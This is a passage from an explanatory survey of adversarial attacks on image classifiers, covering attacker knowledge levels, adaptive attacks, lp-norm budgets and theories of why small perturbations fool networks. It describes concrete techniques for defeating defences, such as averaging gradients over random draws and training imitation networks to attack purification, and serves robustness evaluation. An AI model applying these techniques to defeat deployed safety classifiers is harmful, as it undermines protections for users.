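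White-box tests also cover more attackers. Someone with the weights can compute the answer to any query and build any substitute model that an outsider could, so they can carry out any attack open to a less informed attacker. A model that withstands everything they could do therefore also withstands less informed attackers, provided that both may make the same changes to the input. But a model can withstand less informed attackers and still fail against a white-box attack. Sitawarin and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 model that kept 88.6% accuracy against the best of their 264 transfer attacks, but a white-box gradient attack with enough steps reduced its accuracy to 0%.

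An attacker with white-box access could use any attack, but a test includes only a few. A model may withstand a standard gradient attack and still fail against a query attack that needs no gradients. Tramèr and colleagues sometimes used query attacks even on models whose weights they had. A thorough white-box test should therefore include attacks that don't need white-box access.

### What a defender may keep secret

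Kerckhoffs' principle allows for a key, so a defender may keep some information secret. Carlini and colleagues require that the secret be easy to replace if it leaks, and that an attacker not be able to extract it by querying the system.

Suppose a defender picks one random vector $v$ and adds it to every output, so that users receive $f(x)+v$. The defender can easily replace $v$, but an attacker who knows the weights can defeat the defence with a single query. The attacker computes $f(x)$ and subtracts it from the output returned for the same $x$, which gives $v$.

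A defence that draws new random numbers for every query is different, because what the attacker learns from one answer says nothing about the next draw. The attacker may know the distribution from which the numbers come, and the defence still follows Kerckhoffs' principle. That makes the secret legitimate, but it may not make the model robust. If $f_r(x)$ is the output when the random draw is $r$, an attacker with the weights can make $n$ draws of their own and average the gradients:

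$$\nabla_x\, \mathbb{E}_r[f_r(x)] \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \nabla_x f_{r_j}(x)$$

The result points towards a perturbation that works for most draws, but it takes $n$ times as much computation. Tramèr and colleagues describe this as the standard way to attack a randomised defence.

The weights are a rather poor choice of secret key for a defense, because replacing them means training a new model. Attackers can also use queries to recover information about a model, which NIST lists as a separate attack called model extraction. An attacker who uses a transfer attack may not need the weights.

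### Adaptive attacks

An attacker designs an adaptive attack after the defence is complete, using everything known about it. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) adds that only the threat model should restrict such an attack, and that defenders who change the defence need a new adaptive attack against it. The paper compares this final attack to evaluating a model on test data not used in its training.

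The opposite is a "zero-knowledge" test, in which the attacker is unaware of the defence. Such a test shows little because existing attacks were tuned against older defences and may fail against a new one for accidental reasons. For example, a defence might distort the gradient and stop an attack that follows it without removing any adversarial inputs. Carlini and colleagues see no justification for studying this attacker. One 2017 paper included zero-knowledge attacks only to show that some defences failed even against those, and the guide reports that its authors now regret not having made that explicit.

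By 2020 nearly all new defence papers included an adaptive attack, up from about a third in 2018 and almost none in 2017. Tramèr and colleagues examined thirteen defences from leading machine-learning conferences and got past every one, although almost all had been tested with an adaptive attack. In most cases they reduced accuracy to that of an undefended model. They contacted the researchers who had proposed the defences, and all who replied agreed that the attacks worked.

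The new attacks used only known techniques and were simpler than those in the original papers. A common mistake had been to reuse an attack adapted to an earlier defence without working out what the new defence required. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that adaptive attacks cannot be automated. They chose the thirteen defences to illustrate different ideas, so the result does not give a failure rate for defences in general. It does show that the claim "tested with adaptive attacks" is weak evidence on its own, and that a reader also needs to know what the testers tried and why they expected it to work.

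### A defence tested at three levels of knowledge

Räber and colleagues show how much the result can depend on the attacker's knowledge. They studied a form of purification, which means cleaning an image before classifying it. Their defences compress and reconstruct the image to try to discard the perturbation along with other fine detail. They tested several compression methods with two ImageNet classifiers, against attackers with each of the three levels of knowledge in the right-hand column of the earlier table.

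The main attack took ten gradient steps. The grey-box attacker could not differentiate the compressor, so the researchers trained a neural network to imitate it and used the gradients of the imitation. These are the accuracies for one classifier, ResNet-50, when the attacker could change each pixel value by up to 4/255:

| Compression method | No attack | Black-box: unaware of the defence | Grey-box: imitation network | White-box: true gradients |
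|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG | 70.3% | 65.7% | 5.2% | 8.7% |
| Hyperprior | 78.7% | 48.8% | 1.0% | 78.8% |
| HiFiC | 61.5% | 59.5% | 24.0% | 11.8% |
| CRDR, high-realism setting | 61.7% | 59.8% | 47.6% | 35.9% |

The compression defences JPEG, HiFiC and CRDR all appear very effective against an attacker who doesn't know about them, each losing less than five percentage points of accuracy. JPEG is nearly useless once the attacker knows about the compression.

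The attacker with full access did no damage to Hyperprior, a neural network trained to compress images, while the attacker with less access reduced its accuracy to 1.0%. The white-box attack failed because Hyperprior's gradients carry almost no useful information. When the researchers replaced them with random numbers, the attack did about equally well. A real white-box attacker could train an imitation network too, so Hyperprior's robust accuracy against a fully informed attacker is at most 1.0%. A tester who ran only the standard white-box attack would have reported 78.8%.

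Räber and colleagues were mainly interested in why CRDR held up better. Its compressor has a realism setting that controls how strongly it favours reconstructions that look like natural photographs, if necessary by inventing plausible texture for details such as leaves. In the white-box test, accuracy was 35.9% with the high-realism setting and 16.3% with the low-realism setting. The researchers looked for signs that realism was merely making the gradients unreliable but found none, so they argue that realism makes images harder to attack.

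The advantage seems real, but the figures in the table are too high. In a longer test on 5,000 images, accuracy in the high-realism setting fell from 36.1% after ten steps to 19.2% after 400, and in the low-realism setting from 16.2% to 7.7%. Part of the gap existed before any attack, because accuracy on clean images was 46% in the low-realism setting and 62% in the high-realism setting. Putting CRDR in front of eleven classifiers that were already robust lowered the accuracy of all of them.

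Computing time also limited the study. The researchers left out compressors based on diffusion models, which build an image by removing noise in many steps and give the most realistic results. One existing diffusion defence takes more than an hour to process 100 images on a single graphics card, while CRDR takes 1.5 seconds, and an attacker has to run the defence many times for each image. A slow defence can therefore look strong because nobody has run a proper attack on it. In a small test, the team still reduced the diffusion defence's accuracy to about 20% with a budget of 8/255.

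### When white-box results overstate the risk

Sitawarin and colleagues think researchers have taken the white-box attacker too seriously. A company that runs a model behind an interface can keep the weights secret, return only labels, limit queries and watch for suspicious patterns. But it cannot stop someone from downloading a public model and using it to try a transfer attack. The team therefore built PubDef, a defence against transfer attacks, by training a classifier on adversarial inputs made from three or four public models.

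On ImageNet, PubDef, which aims only to resist transfer attacks, kept 63.0% accuracy under the best transfer attack, compared with 36.2% for the best model of the same architecture that others had trained to resist white-box attacks. It also classified 78.6% of clean images correctly, compared with 63.0% for that model and 80.4% for an undefended one. A company worried only about transfer attacks would lose a lot of accuracy by choosing the model that did better in white-box tests.

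But the company would have to be confident in its other protections. On CIFAR-10, the Square Attack with 1,000 queries per image reduced PubDef's accuracy to 8.8%. Adding random noise to defend against queries raised this to 79.8% but lowered clean accuracy from 96.1% to 88.9%. With the same noise, the white-box-trained model had nearly the same accuracy under attack, 78.9%, and 85.0% clean accuracy. An attacker who knew about the noise could also repeat each query and average the answers, which would use up the query budget faster but might make the attack stronger.

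Sitawarin and colleagues acknowledge that PubDef is suitable only while the weights stay secret. If a company installs the model on customers' devices, someone may recover the weights. A well-funded attacker could also train a private substitute that differs from the public models.

How much the attacker should be assumed to know depends on the purpose of the test. NIST describes black-box attacks as the most practical kind. For a spam filter whose attackers cannot see the model, a tester can reasonably limit the attacker to the queries that the service allows, as long as the attacker still knows what defence is in place. That reason for hiding the weights does not apply to a test of worst-case reliability, such as one for a self-driving car's vision system.

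## Why is the change bounded by a norm, and why is a small bound enough to fool a model?

Without a limit on the change, an attacker could replace a photograph of a cat with one of a dog, and the test would count the correct answer, "dog", as an error. Carlini and colleagues explain that the usual definition of an adversarial input assumes that a small enough change does not alter the true class, so a model that then predicts a different class must be wrong.

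A limit that is too loose makes the test meaningless. Suppose pixel values run from 0 to 1 and the attacker may change each by up to 0.5. The attacker can then turn every image into the same grey image, with every value at 0.5. A classifier can give this image only one label. If the test set has ten classes of equal size, as CIFAR-10 does, that label is wrong for nine images out of ten, so no classifier can have a robust accuracy above 10%.

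A norm is a formula for the length of a list of numbers, so anyone can compute whether a perturbation is within the budget. If the limit were stated in words, such as "no visible change", people would disagree about particular images, and a program could not check it. Two papers that use the same norm, budget and images are testing the same claim. The permitted set is also easy to search, because a program that steps outside it can return with simple arithmetic, for example by cutting any change larger than $\epsilon$ down to $\epsilon$.

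### Four measures of size

For a perturbation $\delta$ with $m$ values, the $\ell_p$ norm is

$$\|\delta\|_p = \Big(\sum_{i=1}^{m} |\delta_i|^p\Big)^{1/p}.$$

With $p=1$ this is the sum of the absolute changes, and with $p=2$ it is the Euclidean length. As $p$ grows, the largest change increasingly dominates the sum, and in the limit only that change counts, which gives $\ell_\infty$. The $\ell_0$ measure is the number of values that change. It is not strictly a norm, because doubling every change doubles a norm but leaves this number the same.

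| Measure | Definition | Size of $\delta = (0.03, -0.04, 0)$ | What a small budget permits |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\ell_0$ | Number of changed values | 2 | Changes of any size to a few values |
| $\ell_1$ | Sum of the changes | 0.07 | A large change to one value, or tiny changes to many |
| $\ell_2$ | Euclidean length | 0.05 | The same choice, but with a discount for spreading the change out |
| $\ell_\infty$ | Largest single change | 0.04 | A small change to every value at once |

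The $\ell_2$ norm squares each change, so many small changes add less to it than one large change of the same total size. Changing ten values by 0.01 each gives the same $\ell_1$ norm as changing one value by 0.1, but less than a third of the $\ell_2$ norm. On a photograph, an $\ell_0$ attacker might add a few bright dots, while an $\ell_\infty$ attacker would cover the whole picture with a faint pattern.

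These definitions vary in detail. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) describes $\ell_0$ as the number of altered pixels, but a pixel in a colour image has three values (red, green and blue), so counting altered values instead can give a number up to three times as high. *Taking Care of The Discretization Problem* (2019) argues for measuring distances between images whose pixel values are whole numbers, as they are in image files.

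The appropriate norm may depend on the type of data. Carlini and colleagues suggest $\ell_0$ for inputs made of yes-or-no features. Such a feature can only change from 0 to 1 or back, so an $\ell_\infty$ budget below 1 permits no change and a budget of 1 permits any change. For images, researchers often choose a norm out of habit. *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary Lp Norms in Adversarial Attacks* (2026) states that researchers regularly default to a $p$ of 1, 2 or $\infty$ "without further investigation", and examines the values between 1 and 2.

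### The usual budgets

*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) is a public leaderboard of robust image classifiers with fixed budgets. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (a similar collection with 100 classes), the attacker may use a perturbation with an $\ell_\infty$ norm of up to 8/255 or, on a separate leaderboard, an $\ell_2$ norm of up to 0.5. On ImageNet the $\ell_\infty$ budget is 4/255. These values come from earlier researchers, who chose them so that no permitted perturbation should change an image's true label.

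These figures assume pixel values between 0 and 1. On the original scale of 0 to 255, the first budget would be 8. Some researchers rescale images in other ways before training. Goodfellow and colleagues attacked a CIFAR-10 model with an $\epsilon$ of 0.1 after preprocessing the images so that pixel values had a standard deviation of about 0.5, so their 0.1 is not directly comparable with 8/255.

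Neither of the CIFAR-10 sets contains the other. An image has 32 × 32 pixels with three values each, or 3,072 values in all. Changing every one of them by 8/255 gives a perturbation of Euclidean length

$$\sqrt{3072} \times \frac{8}{255} \approx 1.74,$$

which is more than three times the $\ell_2$ budget. But the $\ell_2$ budget lets the attacker move a single value by 0.5, half of its range and about 16 times what the $\ell_\infty$ budget permits. If an attacker with the $\ell_2$ budget wanted to change values by the full 8/255, the budget would run out after about 250 of them. Spread evenly over the whole image, it allows only about 2.3/255 per value.

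A model can therefore pass one test and fail the other. In an example from Carlini and colleagues, a defence is claimed to withstand changes with an $\ell_2$ norm of up to 1.5, and an attack uses changes with an $\ell_\infty$ norm below 0.1. On a CIFAR-10 image, such a change can have an $\ell_2$ norm of up to 5.5, far above the claimed limit.

There is a rough rule for matching budgets across norms. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, suggest holding the typical change per value constant, which gives

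$$\epsilon_p = \epsilon_\infty\, m^{1/p}.$$

By this rule, the $\ell_2$ counterpart of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 is 1.74, so the leaderboard's $\ell_2$ bound of 0.5 is much smaller. A higher robust accuracy under the $\ell_2$ bound may only reflect this difference in size.

### A classifier with three inputs

A linear classifier shows how such small budgets can change a label. Take one with three inputs, weights $w = (2, -1, 0.5)$ and an offset $b = -1$. It computes the score $w \cdot x + b$ and answers "yes" if the score is above zero. For the input $x = (0.5, 0.2, 0.7)$, the score is

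$$2(0.5) - 1(0.2) + 0.5(0.7) - 1 = 0.15,$$

so the answer is "yes".

An attacker with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.05 can change all three values by 0.05. To lower the score, they reduce the values that have positive weights and raise the one with a negative weight, so $\delta = (-0.05, +0.05, -0.05)$. The score falls by

$$0.05 \times (2 + 1 + 0.5) = 0.05 \times 3.5 = 0.175$$

to $-0.025$, and the answer becomes "no". There are eight ways to choose the signs of three changes of this size, and the other seven all leave the answer at "yes". Someone who picked the signs at random would succeed one time in eight.

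The same number, 0.05, is not enough as an $\ell_2$ budget. Changing all three values by 0.05 would give a length of about 0.087, which is too long. The best the attacker can do is to make each change proportional to its weight, which gives $\delta \approx (-0.044, +0.022, -0.011)$. The score then falls by

$$0.05 \times \sqrt{2^2 + 1^2 + 0.5^2} \approx 0.115$$

to about 0.035, and the answer is still "yes". With an $\ell_1$ budget of 0.05, the attacker should spend everything on the first value, because it has the largest weight. The score falls by 0.1 and the answer again holds. An $\ell_0$ budget of one value is easily enough, since moving any one of the three inputs to 0 or 1, whichever lowers the score, changes the answer.

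These results follow from a general formula. If the attacker's budget is $\epsilon$ in the $\ell_p$ norm, the most they can move a linear score is

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_p \le \epsilon} w \cdot \delta = \epsilon\, \|w\|_q, \qquad \text{where } \frac{1}{p} + \frac{1}{q} = 1.$$

The norm on the right, called the dual norm, is $\ell_1$ for an $\ell_\infty$ budget, $\ell_2$ for an $\ell_2$ budget and $\ell_\infty$ for an $\ell_1$ budget. This is why the calculations above used the sum of the weights' sizes, their Euclidean length and the largest weight. Zhao proves the formula with Hölder's inequality, by which $w \cdot \delta$ never exceeds $\|w\|_q \|\delta\|_p$. The proof then needs only a perturbation that reaches this limit. *Multiple Perturbation Attack* (2022) lists such perturbations, which the example used: the signs of the weights for $\ell_\infty$, a scaled copy of the weights for $\ell_2$,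 and a change to the single value with the largest weight for $\ell_1$.

Dividing the score by the dual norm gives the distance from an input to the boundary where the answer changes:

$$\frac{|w \cdot x + b|}{\|w\|_q}.$$

In the example this is about 0.043 for $\ell_\infty$, 0.065 for $\ell_2$ and 0.075 for $\ell_1$. A budget of 0.05 exceeds only the first.

Close to a given input, a neural network's loss is nearly linear, and the gradient at that input takes the place of the fixed weights $w$. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues show that, to this approximation, an attacker can raise the loss by $\epsilon\, \|\nabla_x L\|_q$. The approximation gets worse as the budget $\epsilon$ grows, because the gradient may change as the input moves.

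Attacks on real networks also differ from the linear recipe under $\ell_1$. *A Unified Gradient Regularization Family for Adversarial Examples* (2015) calls it intuitive to put the whole budget into one direction, but a pixel value can only go up to 1 or down to 0, so a larger budget has to be spread over several values. *How Much Do $\ell_1$ Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (2026) also capped the size of each single change. Whether the more spread-out attacks still worked depended on the model and the attack. Trimming a finished perturbation to fit the cap could do far worse than accounting for the cap during the search, by up to 88 percentage points.

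### Many small changes add up

In the three-value example, the attacker succeeded only because the score was already close to zero. Images give an attacker far more values to work with. Suppose a linear classifier for CIFAR-10 images has 3,072 weights, each of size 0.01. With an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255, the score can move by

$$3072 \times 0.01 \times \frac{8}{255} \approx 0.96.$$

Each change contributes only about 0.0003, but the attacker chooses the signs so that every change moves the score in the same direction. If the signs were random, most of the contributions would cancel and the score would typically move by about 0.017, which is 55 times less (the square root of 3,072). Random noise therefore does much less harm than a crafted perturbation of the same size.

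Goodfellow and colleagues proposed in 2014 that adversarial inputs work because many small changes add up in a linear model. If the model has $m$ weights of average size $a$, an attacker can move its score by $\epsilon a m$, which grows with the number of inputs while the $\ell_\infty$ size of the perturbation stays at $\epsilon$. They argued that neural networks are vulnerable because they are too linear, since designers deliberately build them from nearly linear parts to make them easier to train. Others had previously suspected that the cause was extreme nonlinearity.

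Their evidence included a linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6%. When they changed every pixel value by 0.25 in the worst direction, the error rate rose to 99%. They also attacked neural networks as if the networks were linear, changing every pixel value by $\epsilon$ in a single step, up or down according to the sign of the gradient. With $\epsilon$ also at 0.25, one MNIST network misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits. Training the network on digits with random changes of $\pm\epsilon$ only lowered the error rate to 86.2%. Training a larger network on the worst-case changes lowered it to 17.9%.

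The size of the effect needs a correction. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues point out that a network with more inputs usually has smaller weights, because the people who train it set the starting weights at a typical size of about $1/\sqrt{m}$ to keep the signal from growing as it passes through the layers. The possible change in the score is then roughly

$$\epsilon \times m \times \frac{1}{\sqrt{m}} = \epsilon\sqrt{m}.$$

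An image with four times as many pixels is therefore about twice as vulnerable. The team proved that vulnerability grows at this rate in many common types of network before training.

To see whether it survives training, they enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 pixels a side to 64, 128 and 256 by copying pixels, and trained a network on each size. Clean accuracy stayed the same, but the networks for larger images were more vulnerable, and their gradients grew roughly in proportion to $\sqrt{m}$. The enlarged images contain no new information and look the same to a person, so this is good evidence that the problem lies at least partly in the networks rather than the images. The dependence on size weakened as they strengthened adversarial training, and eventually disappeared. However, the attacks in this experiment changed each value by at most 0.08% of its range, compared with about 3% for a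 budget of 8/255, and a linear approximation is most accurate for tiny changes.

*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the linear account directly. Many common networks are piecewise linear, meaning that they divide the input space into regions and follow a single linear formula within each. The paper argues that if the linear account were right, an input and its adversarial version should lie in the same region. Instead, they lay in different regions, and a line from the input in the direction of the attack crossed more regions than a line in a random direction. The paper concludes that this falsifies the account's fundamental assumption.

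That conclusion seems too strong, because the formulas in neighbouring regions may be very similar, in which case crossing many of them would matter little. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues also found that the average size of a network's gradients predicted its vulnerability very closely, whichever training method they used. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) raise a more serious difficulty for the linear account in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*. Attacks work better when they take many small steps and recompute the gradient after each, but on a truly linear model the extra steps would gain nothing. The linear account probably explains much, but not all, of why small changes are enough.

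### Patterns that predict the label but break easily

The linear account also leaves open why training produces weights that an attacker can exploit. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that the weights pick up real patterns in the data. They define a feature as any number computed from an input, $u(x)$, such as a measure of how furry an image looks. For a task with two labels, $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, a feature is useful if it tends to agree with the label:

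$$\mathbb{E}[\,y\,u(x)\,] > 0.$$

A useful feature is non-robust if the attacker can make it point the wrong way on average:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\|\delta\|_p \le \epsilon} y\,u(x+\delta)\Big] < 0.$$

Ordinary training rewards a network for using any feature that helps it predict the label, even if people cannot see the feature or a small perturbation would reverse it.

To show that such features exist, the team created a training set in which every label looks wrong. They took each CIFAR-10 training image, chose a target class, and perturbed the image slightly until a standard network assigned it to that class. They then labelled the image with the target class, so a picture that still looked like a dog might be labelled "cat". A new network trained only on these images got 63.3% of normal test images right when the target classes were chosen at random. Guessing would give 10%, and a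 network trained on the original images got 95.3%.

A second version of the experiment is more convincing. With random targets, some trace of the original shapes might still have matched the labels, and a follow-up by another researcher found a small effect of this kind. The second version used a fixed rule under which, for example, all dogs became "cat". A network that learned from visible shapes would then call ordinary dogs cats and do worse than guessing. The new network got 43.7% right, so it must have learned something from the perturbations that also holds for normal photographs.

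The team also tried removing the fragile features. They built images that kept only the features used by an adversarially trained network, then trained a new network on them in the ordinary way. The new network had good accuracy on normal test images and was considerably more robust than a standard model, although it was never trained on adversarial inputs. So the training data, and not only the training method, can make a network vulnerable.

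This account explains transfer attacks well. Two networks that learn from similar data are likely to pick up the same fragile patterns, so a perturbation that reverses those patterns will fool both. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on the mislabelled images from the second version of the experiment. Perturbations made for the original network most often fooled the architectures that had learned most from these images.

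Not every adversarial input works this way. Ilyas and colleagues say in a footnote that their results do not rule out other causes, and that another researcher had built adversarial inputs from which a network could learn nothing useful. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such inputs "adversarial bugs", meaning blind spots specific to one set of weights.

The two accounts disagree about what is at fault, but both can be partly right. Zhao notes that if a model relies on many weak features, an attacker limited by an $\ell_\infty$ bound can shift all of them in the harmful direction at once. On this view, the model uses weak features because they help it classify ordinary images, and a small bound is enough to fool it because the effects of shifting those features add up.

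### How much of image space a class fills

A third group of explanations starts from the geometry of high-dimensional spaces, where a small set can be close to almost every point. Zhao describes a result for points spread evenly over the surface of a sphere in $m$ dimensions. If a classifier has accuracy $p$ above one half, many points lie within a distance of order $\Phi^{-1}(p)/\sqrt{m}$ of an error, where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With 99% accuracy and 3,072 dimensions, this distance is about 0.04 on a sphere of radius 1, up to a constant factor, while two random points are typically about 1.4 apart.

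Real images are not spread evenly over a sphere, and Zhao doubts that this result alone explains adversarial inputs in practice. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues add that neighbouring pixels become more alike as the resolution rises, so images fill less of the available space. But *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) reports experimental evidence that the number of input dimensions matters, both for causing any error and for steering a model to a chosen label.

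Salvatore and colleagues think the important number is instead the dimension of the set of all inputs that a network assigns to a class with high confidence, usually above 90%. To sample this set for the class "cat", they start from an image of random noise, with each pixel value drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. They then follow the gradient to raise the network's confidence in "cat" until it passes the threshold, and repeat this with fresh noise up to a million times.

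They measure the dimension mainly with the participation ratio,

$$d = \frac{\big(\sum_j \lambda_j\big)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2},$$

where $\lambda_j$ is the variance of the samples along the $j$-th of their main directions of variation. If the samples vary equally in ten directions and not at all in the others, $d$ is 10.

For a standard CIFAR-10 network with 94.8% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy, $d$ was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072. For natural photographs of a single class, it was about 10, and a second method, based on the distances between neighbouring samples, gave about 20. On ImageNet, $d$ was over 130,000 out of 150,528 for the network and about 20 for photographs. Nearly all of the images that the network classifies as cats look like noise to a person. CLIP, a model that matches images to text, showed the same pattern. The set of images it matched to a string of random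 letters had about as many dimensions as the set it matched to "a photo of a bedroom".

The proposed explanation is that a set with so many dimensions passes close to every image, so a picture of a dog is never far from something the network confidently calls a cat. Salvatore and colleagues illustrate this with a toy model in which the set is a randomly placed ellipsoid with $d$ dimensions. Each of the $m - d$ directions in which the ellipsoid has no extent adds 1/6 on average to the squared distance from a random point. In 3,072 dimensions, the squared distance falls from about 500 for a set with few dimensions to about 50 for a set with all 3,072. Even the smaller figure is a distance of about 7, four times the length of the longest perturbation that the 8/255 bound permits, so the toy model doesn't show that typical images are within the usual bounds of such a set.

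The team then tested 18 CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench, with robust accuracies from 0% to over 70%. As predicted, networks with higher robust accuracy had sets with fewer dimensions, and random images lay further from those sets. The most robust networks still had a $d$ of about 250. Their samples mostly looked like noise too, but for a few classes with an especially low $d$, such as one network's deer at 80, people could recognise the animal. Robust accuracy alone does not determine $d$, which ranged from about 1,400 to 3,000 across the classes of one network with 43% robust accuracy.

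This correlation is some evidence for the hypothesis, because it could have failed to appear and nobody had trained these networks to reduce the dimension. But it cannot show that a high dimension causes the vulnerability. Adversarial training might lower the dimension and raise robust accuracy through separate mechanisms, or the robustness might itself lower the dimension.

The sampling method makes this last possibility hard to dismiss. If a network is easy to fool, the search needs to change the noise only slightly before the network classifies it as a cat with high confidence, so the samples remain almost pure noise. A million images of pure noise would have a participation ratio of about 3,063, nearly the same as the standard network's. The high ratio may therefore be largely another measure of how easily the network is fooled. Salvatore and colleagues checked that distances measured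 from natural images follow those measured from noise. This makes the distance results more relevant to real attacks, but it does not show which way the causation runs.

A more direct test would be to train networks to lower the dimension and see whether robust accuracy rises. Salvatore and colleagues suggest that other training methods could reduce the dimension, but they have not trained such a network. They also say that researchers do not agree on why adversarial inputs exist.

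## Is a change with a small norm invisible, and does it keep the label?

Descriptions of adversarial inputs often treat three claims as one: people cannot see the change, they would still give the image the same label, and the altered image would not make them suspicious. All three are true of an invisible change, but only one of the last two may be true of a visible one. A photograph of a cat with coloured hexagons drawn over it still shows a cat, but anyone can see the tampering. A handwritten 4 neatly closed at the top looks like an ordinary digit, but people would now label it a 9.

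A robustness test needs the change to keep the label, but the change doesn't have to be invisible. The test counts the model as wrong when its answer on $x+\delta$ differs from $y$, the label of the original image, which is fair only if $y$ is still the right label for $x+\delta$. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, call it a common misunderstanding that adversarial inputs must be invisible by definition. If they had to be, nobody could make one that fools people, because a person who changes their answer has perceived something different.

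For some attacks, it matters whether people become suspicious. Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018), in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, mention airport security staff who might spot a traveller in disguise. To study this, a tester would have to ask people whether they can tell altered images from ordinary ones, as well as what the images show.

Let $O(x)$ be the label that people would give to $x$. Ideally, the attacker could use any perturbation for which $O(x+\delta) = O(x)$. But an attack program cannot ask a person about every perturbation it tries, so researchers use the norm as a stand-in. They assume that

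$$\|\delta\|_p \le \epsilon \;\Longrightarrow\; O(x+\delta) = O(x)$$

and check only the left-hand side. According to Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, a rigorous definition of visual similarity would be extraordinarily difficult to write, because it would have to capture human perception formally. Outside images, there may be no human perception to approximate. *On the Robustness of Domain Constraints* (2021) notes that norms then serve as a somewhat arbitrary limit on the attacker. For network traffic, it adds limits based on the feature values already observed for each class.

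Some permitted changes alter the label, so the assumption that a change within the budget keeps the label is sometimes false. Other changes keep the label but exceed the budget, so the test leaves them out even though they may fool the model.

### Harmless changes with a large norm

If a picture of 32 × 32 pixels has alternating black and white vertical stripes, each one pixel wide, then moving it sideways by one pixel turns every black pixel white and every white pixel black. The perturbation has an $\ell_\infty$ norm of 1 and an $\ell_2$ norm of $\sqrt{3072} \approx 55.4$, the largest values possible, yet the picture looks the same.

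Photographs are smoother, but shifting or rotating them still makes changes with large norms. Sharif and colleagues measured two CIFAR-10 images that Engstrom and colleagues had shifted and rotated to fool a network. In each image, at least 3,010 of the 3,072 values had changed, and the change had an $\ell_2$ norm of at least 15.83 and an $\ell_\infty$ norm of at least 0.87. Both norms are far above the usual budgets of 0.5 for $\ell_2$ and 8/255 (about 0.03) for $\ell_\infty$.

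Engstrom and colleagues tested how much such changes reduce accuracy. They allowed rotations of up to 30 degrees and shifts of up to about 10% of the image's width and height, which is three pixels for CIFAR-10. For each image, they tried every combination of 31 angles, five horizontal shifts and five vertical shifts, 775 in total, and counted the model as correct only if it classified all of them correctly. They also measured accuracy under one random rotation and shift.

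| Dataset | Training | Unaltered images | One random change | Worst of 775 changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Standard | 99.3% | 94.2% | 26.0% |
| MNIST | Adversarial, $\ell_\infty$ | 98.7% | 88.0% | 1.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | Standard | 92.6% | 60.9% | 2.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial, $\ell_\infty$ | 80.2% | 58.3% | 6.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | On rotations and shifts | 91.3% | 92.4% | 69.2% |
| ImageNet | Standard | 76.0% | 63.4% | 31.4% |

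Adversarial training with an $\ell_\infty$ bound barely improved robustness to rotations and shifts on CIFAR-10 and reduced it on MNIST. Training on the worst of ten random rotations and shifts of each image did improve it. Combining rotations and shifts with $\ell_\infty$ perturbations lowered accuracy by roughly the sum of their separate effects, which suggests that the two weaknesses are largely separate.

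These figures concern changes that keep the label but aren't invisible, since a rotation of 30 degrees is easy to see. The standard CIFAR-10 model's drop to 60.9% under a single random change is perhaps the most worrying result for ordinary use, because a camera can be tilted or off-centre without any attacker. To check whether the models failed because the rotation had cut off part of the picture, the researchers added a black border so that nothing was lost. The accuracy of a standard CIFAR-10 network still fell from 91.8% to 6.6%.

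Larger and newer models have a similar problem with more obvious changes. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) laid coloured geometric patterns over photographs from ten easily distinguished ImageNet classes. They put no limit on the norm, and at the hardest setting the pattern was about half opaque. Six people with no time limit stayed above 93% accuracy at every setting. One of the five models compared with them had been fine-tuned on such patterns and did fairly well. The other four often got much worse even at the easiest setting. The patterns make the images look strange but clearly keep the label, and a norm-bounded test would exclude them.

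### Harmful changes with a small norm

Under the $\ell_2$ norm, two different MNIST digits can be closer together than two versions of the same digit. In an example from *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (Goodfellow, 2018), a 7 and a 9 are 3.21 apart, while changing every pixel value of a digit by 0.3 gives a noisy copy that is $0.3 \times \sqrt{784} = 8.4$ from the original. Under the $\ell_\infty$ norm, the noisy copy is closer, at 0.3, than the 7 and the 9 are to each other, at 0.996. Goodfellow concludes that some norms are better than others for deciding which images should share a label.

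A change with a small norm can also alter the label of a photograph if the object is small, because replacing the object changes few pixels. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, turned a goldfinch in an ImageNet photograph into a pineapple with a perturbation whose $\ell_2$ norm was 19. Random noise with the same norm was imperceptible, and any $\ell_2$ bound that allows this noise also allows the change to a pineapple.

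Sharif and colleagues looked for label-changing perturbations within budgets that earlier researchers had used or that seemed reasonable. They recruited 399 people online. One group labelled unaltered images, another labelled images altered to fool only a model, and a third labelled images altered to mislead people as well. For the third group, a member of the team edited MNIST digits by hand. For CIFAR-10, a program searched for images that fooled the model and looked as different from the original as the budget allowed. The table gives the share of answers that matched the original label.

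| Dataset and limit | Unaltered | Altered to fool the model | Altered to mislead people too |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, about 4% to 5% of pixels changed | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_2$ norm of 6 | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_\infty$ norm of 0.1 | 91% | 79% | 36% |

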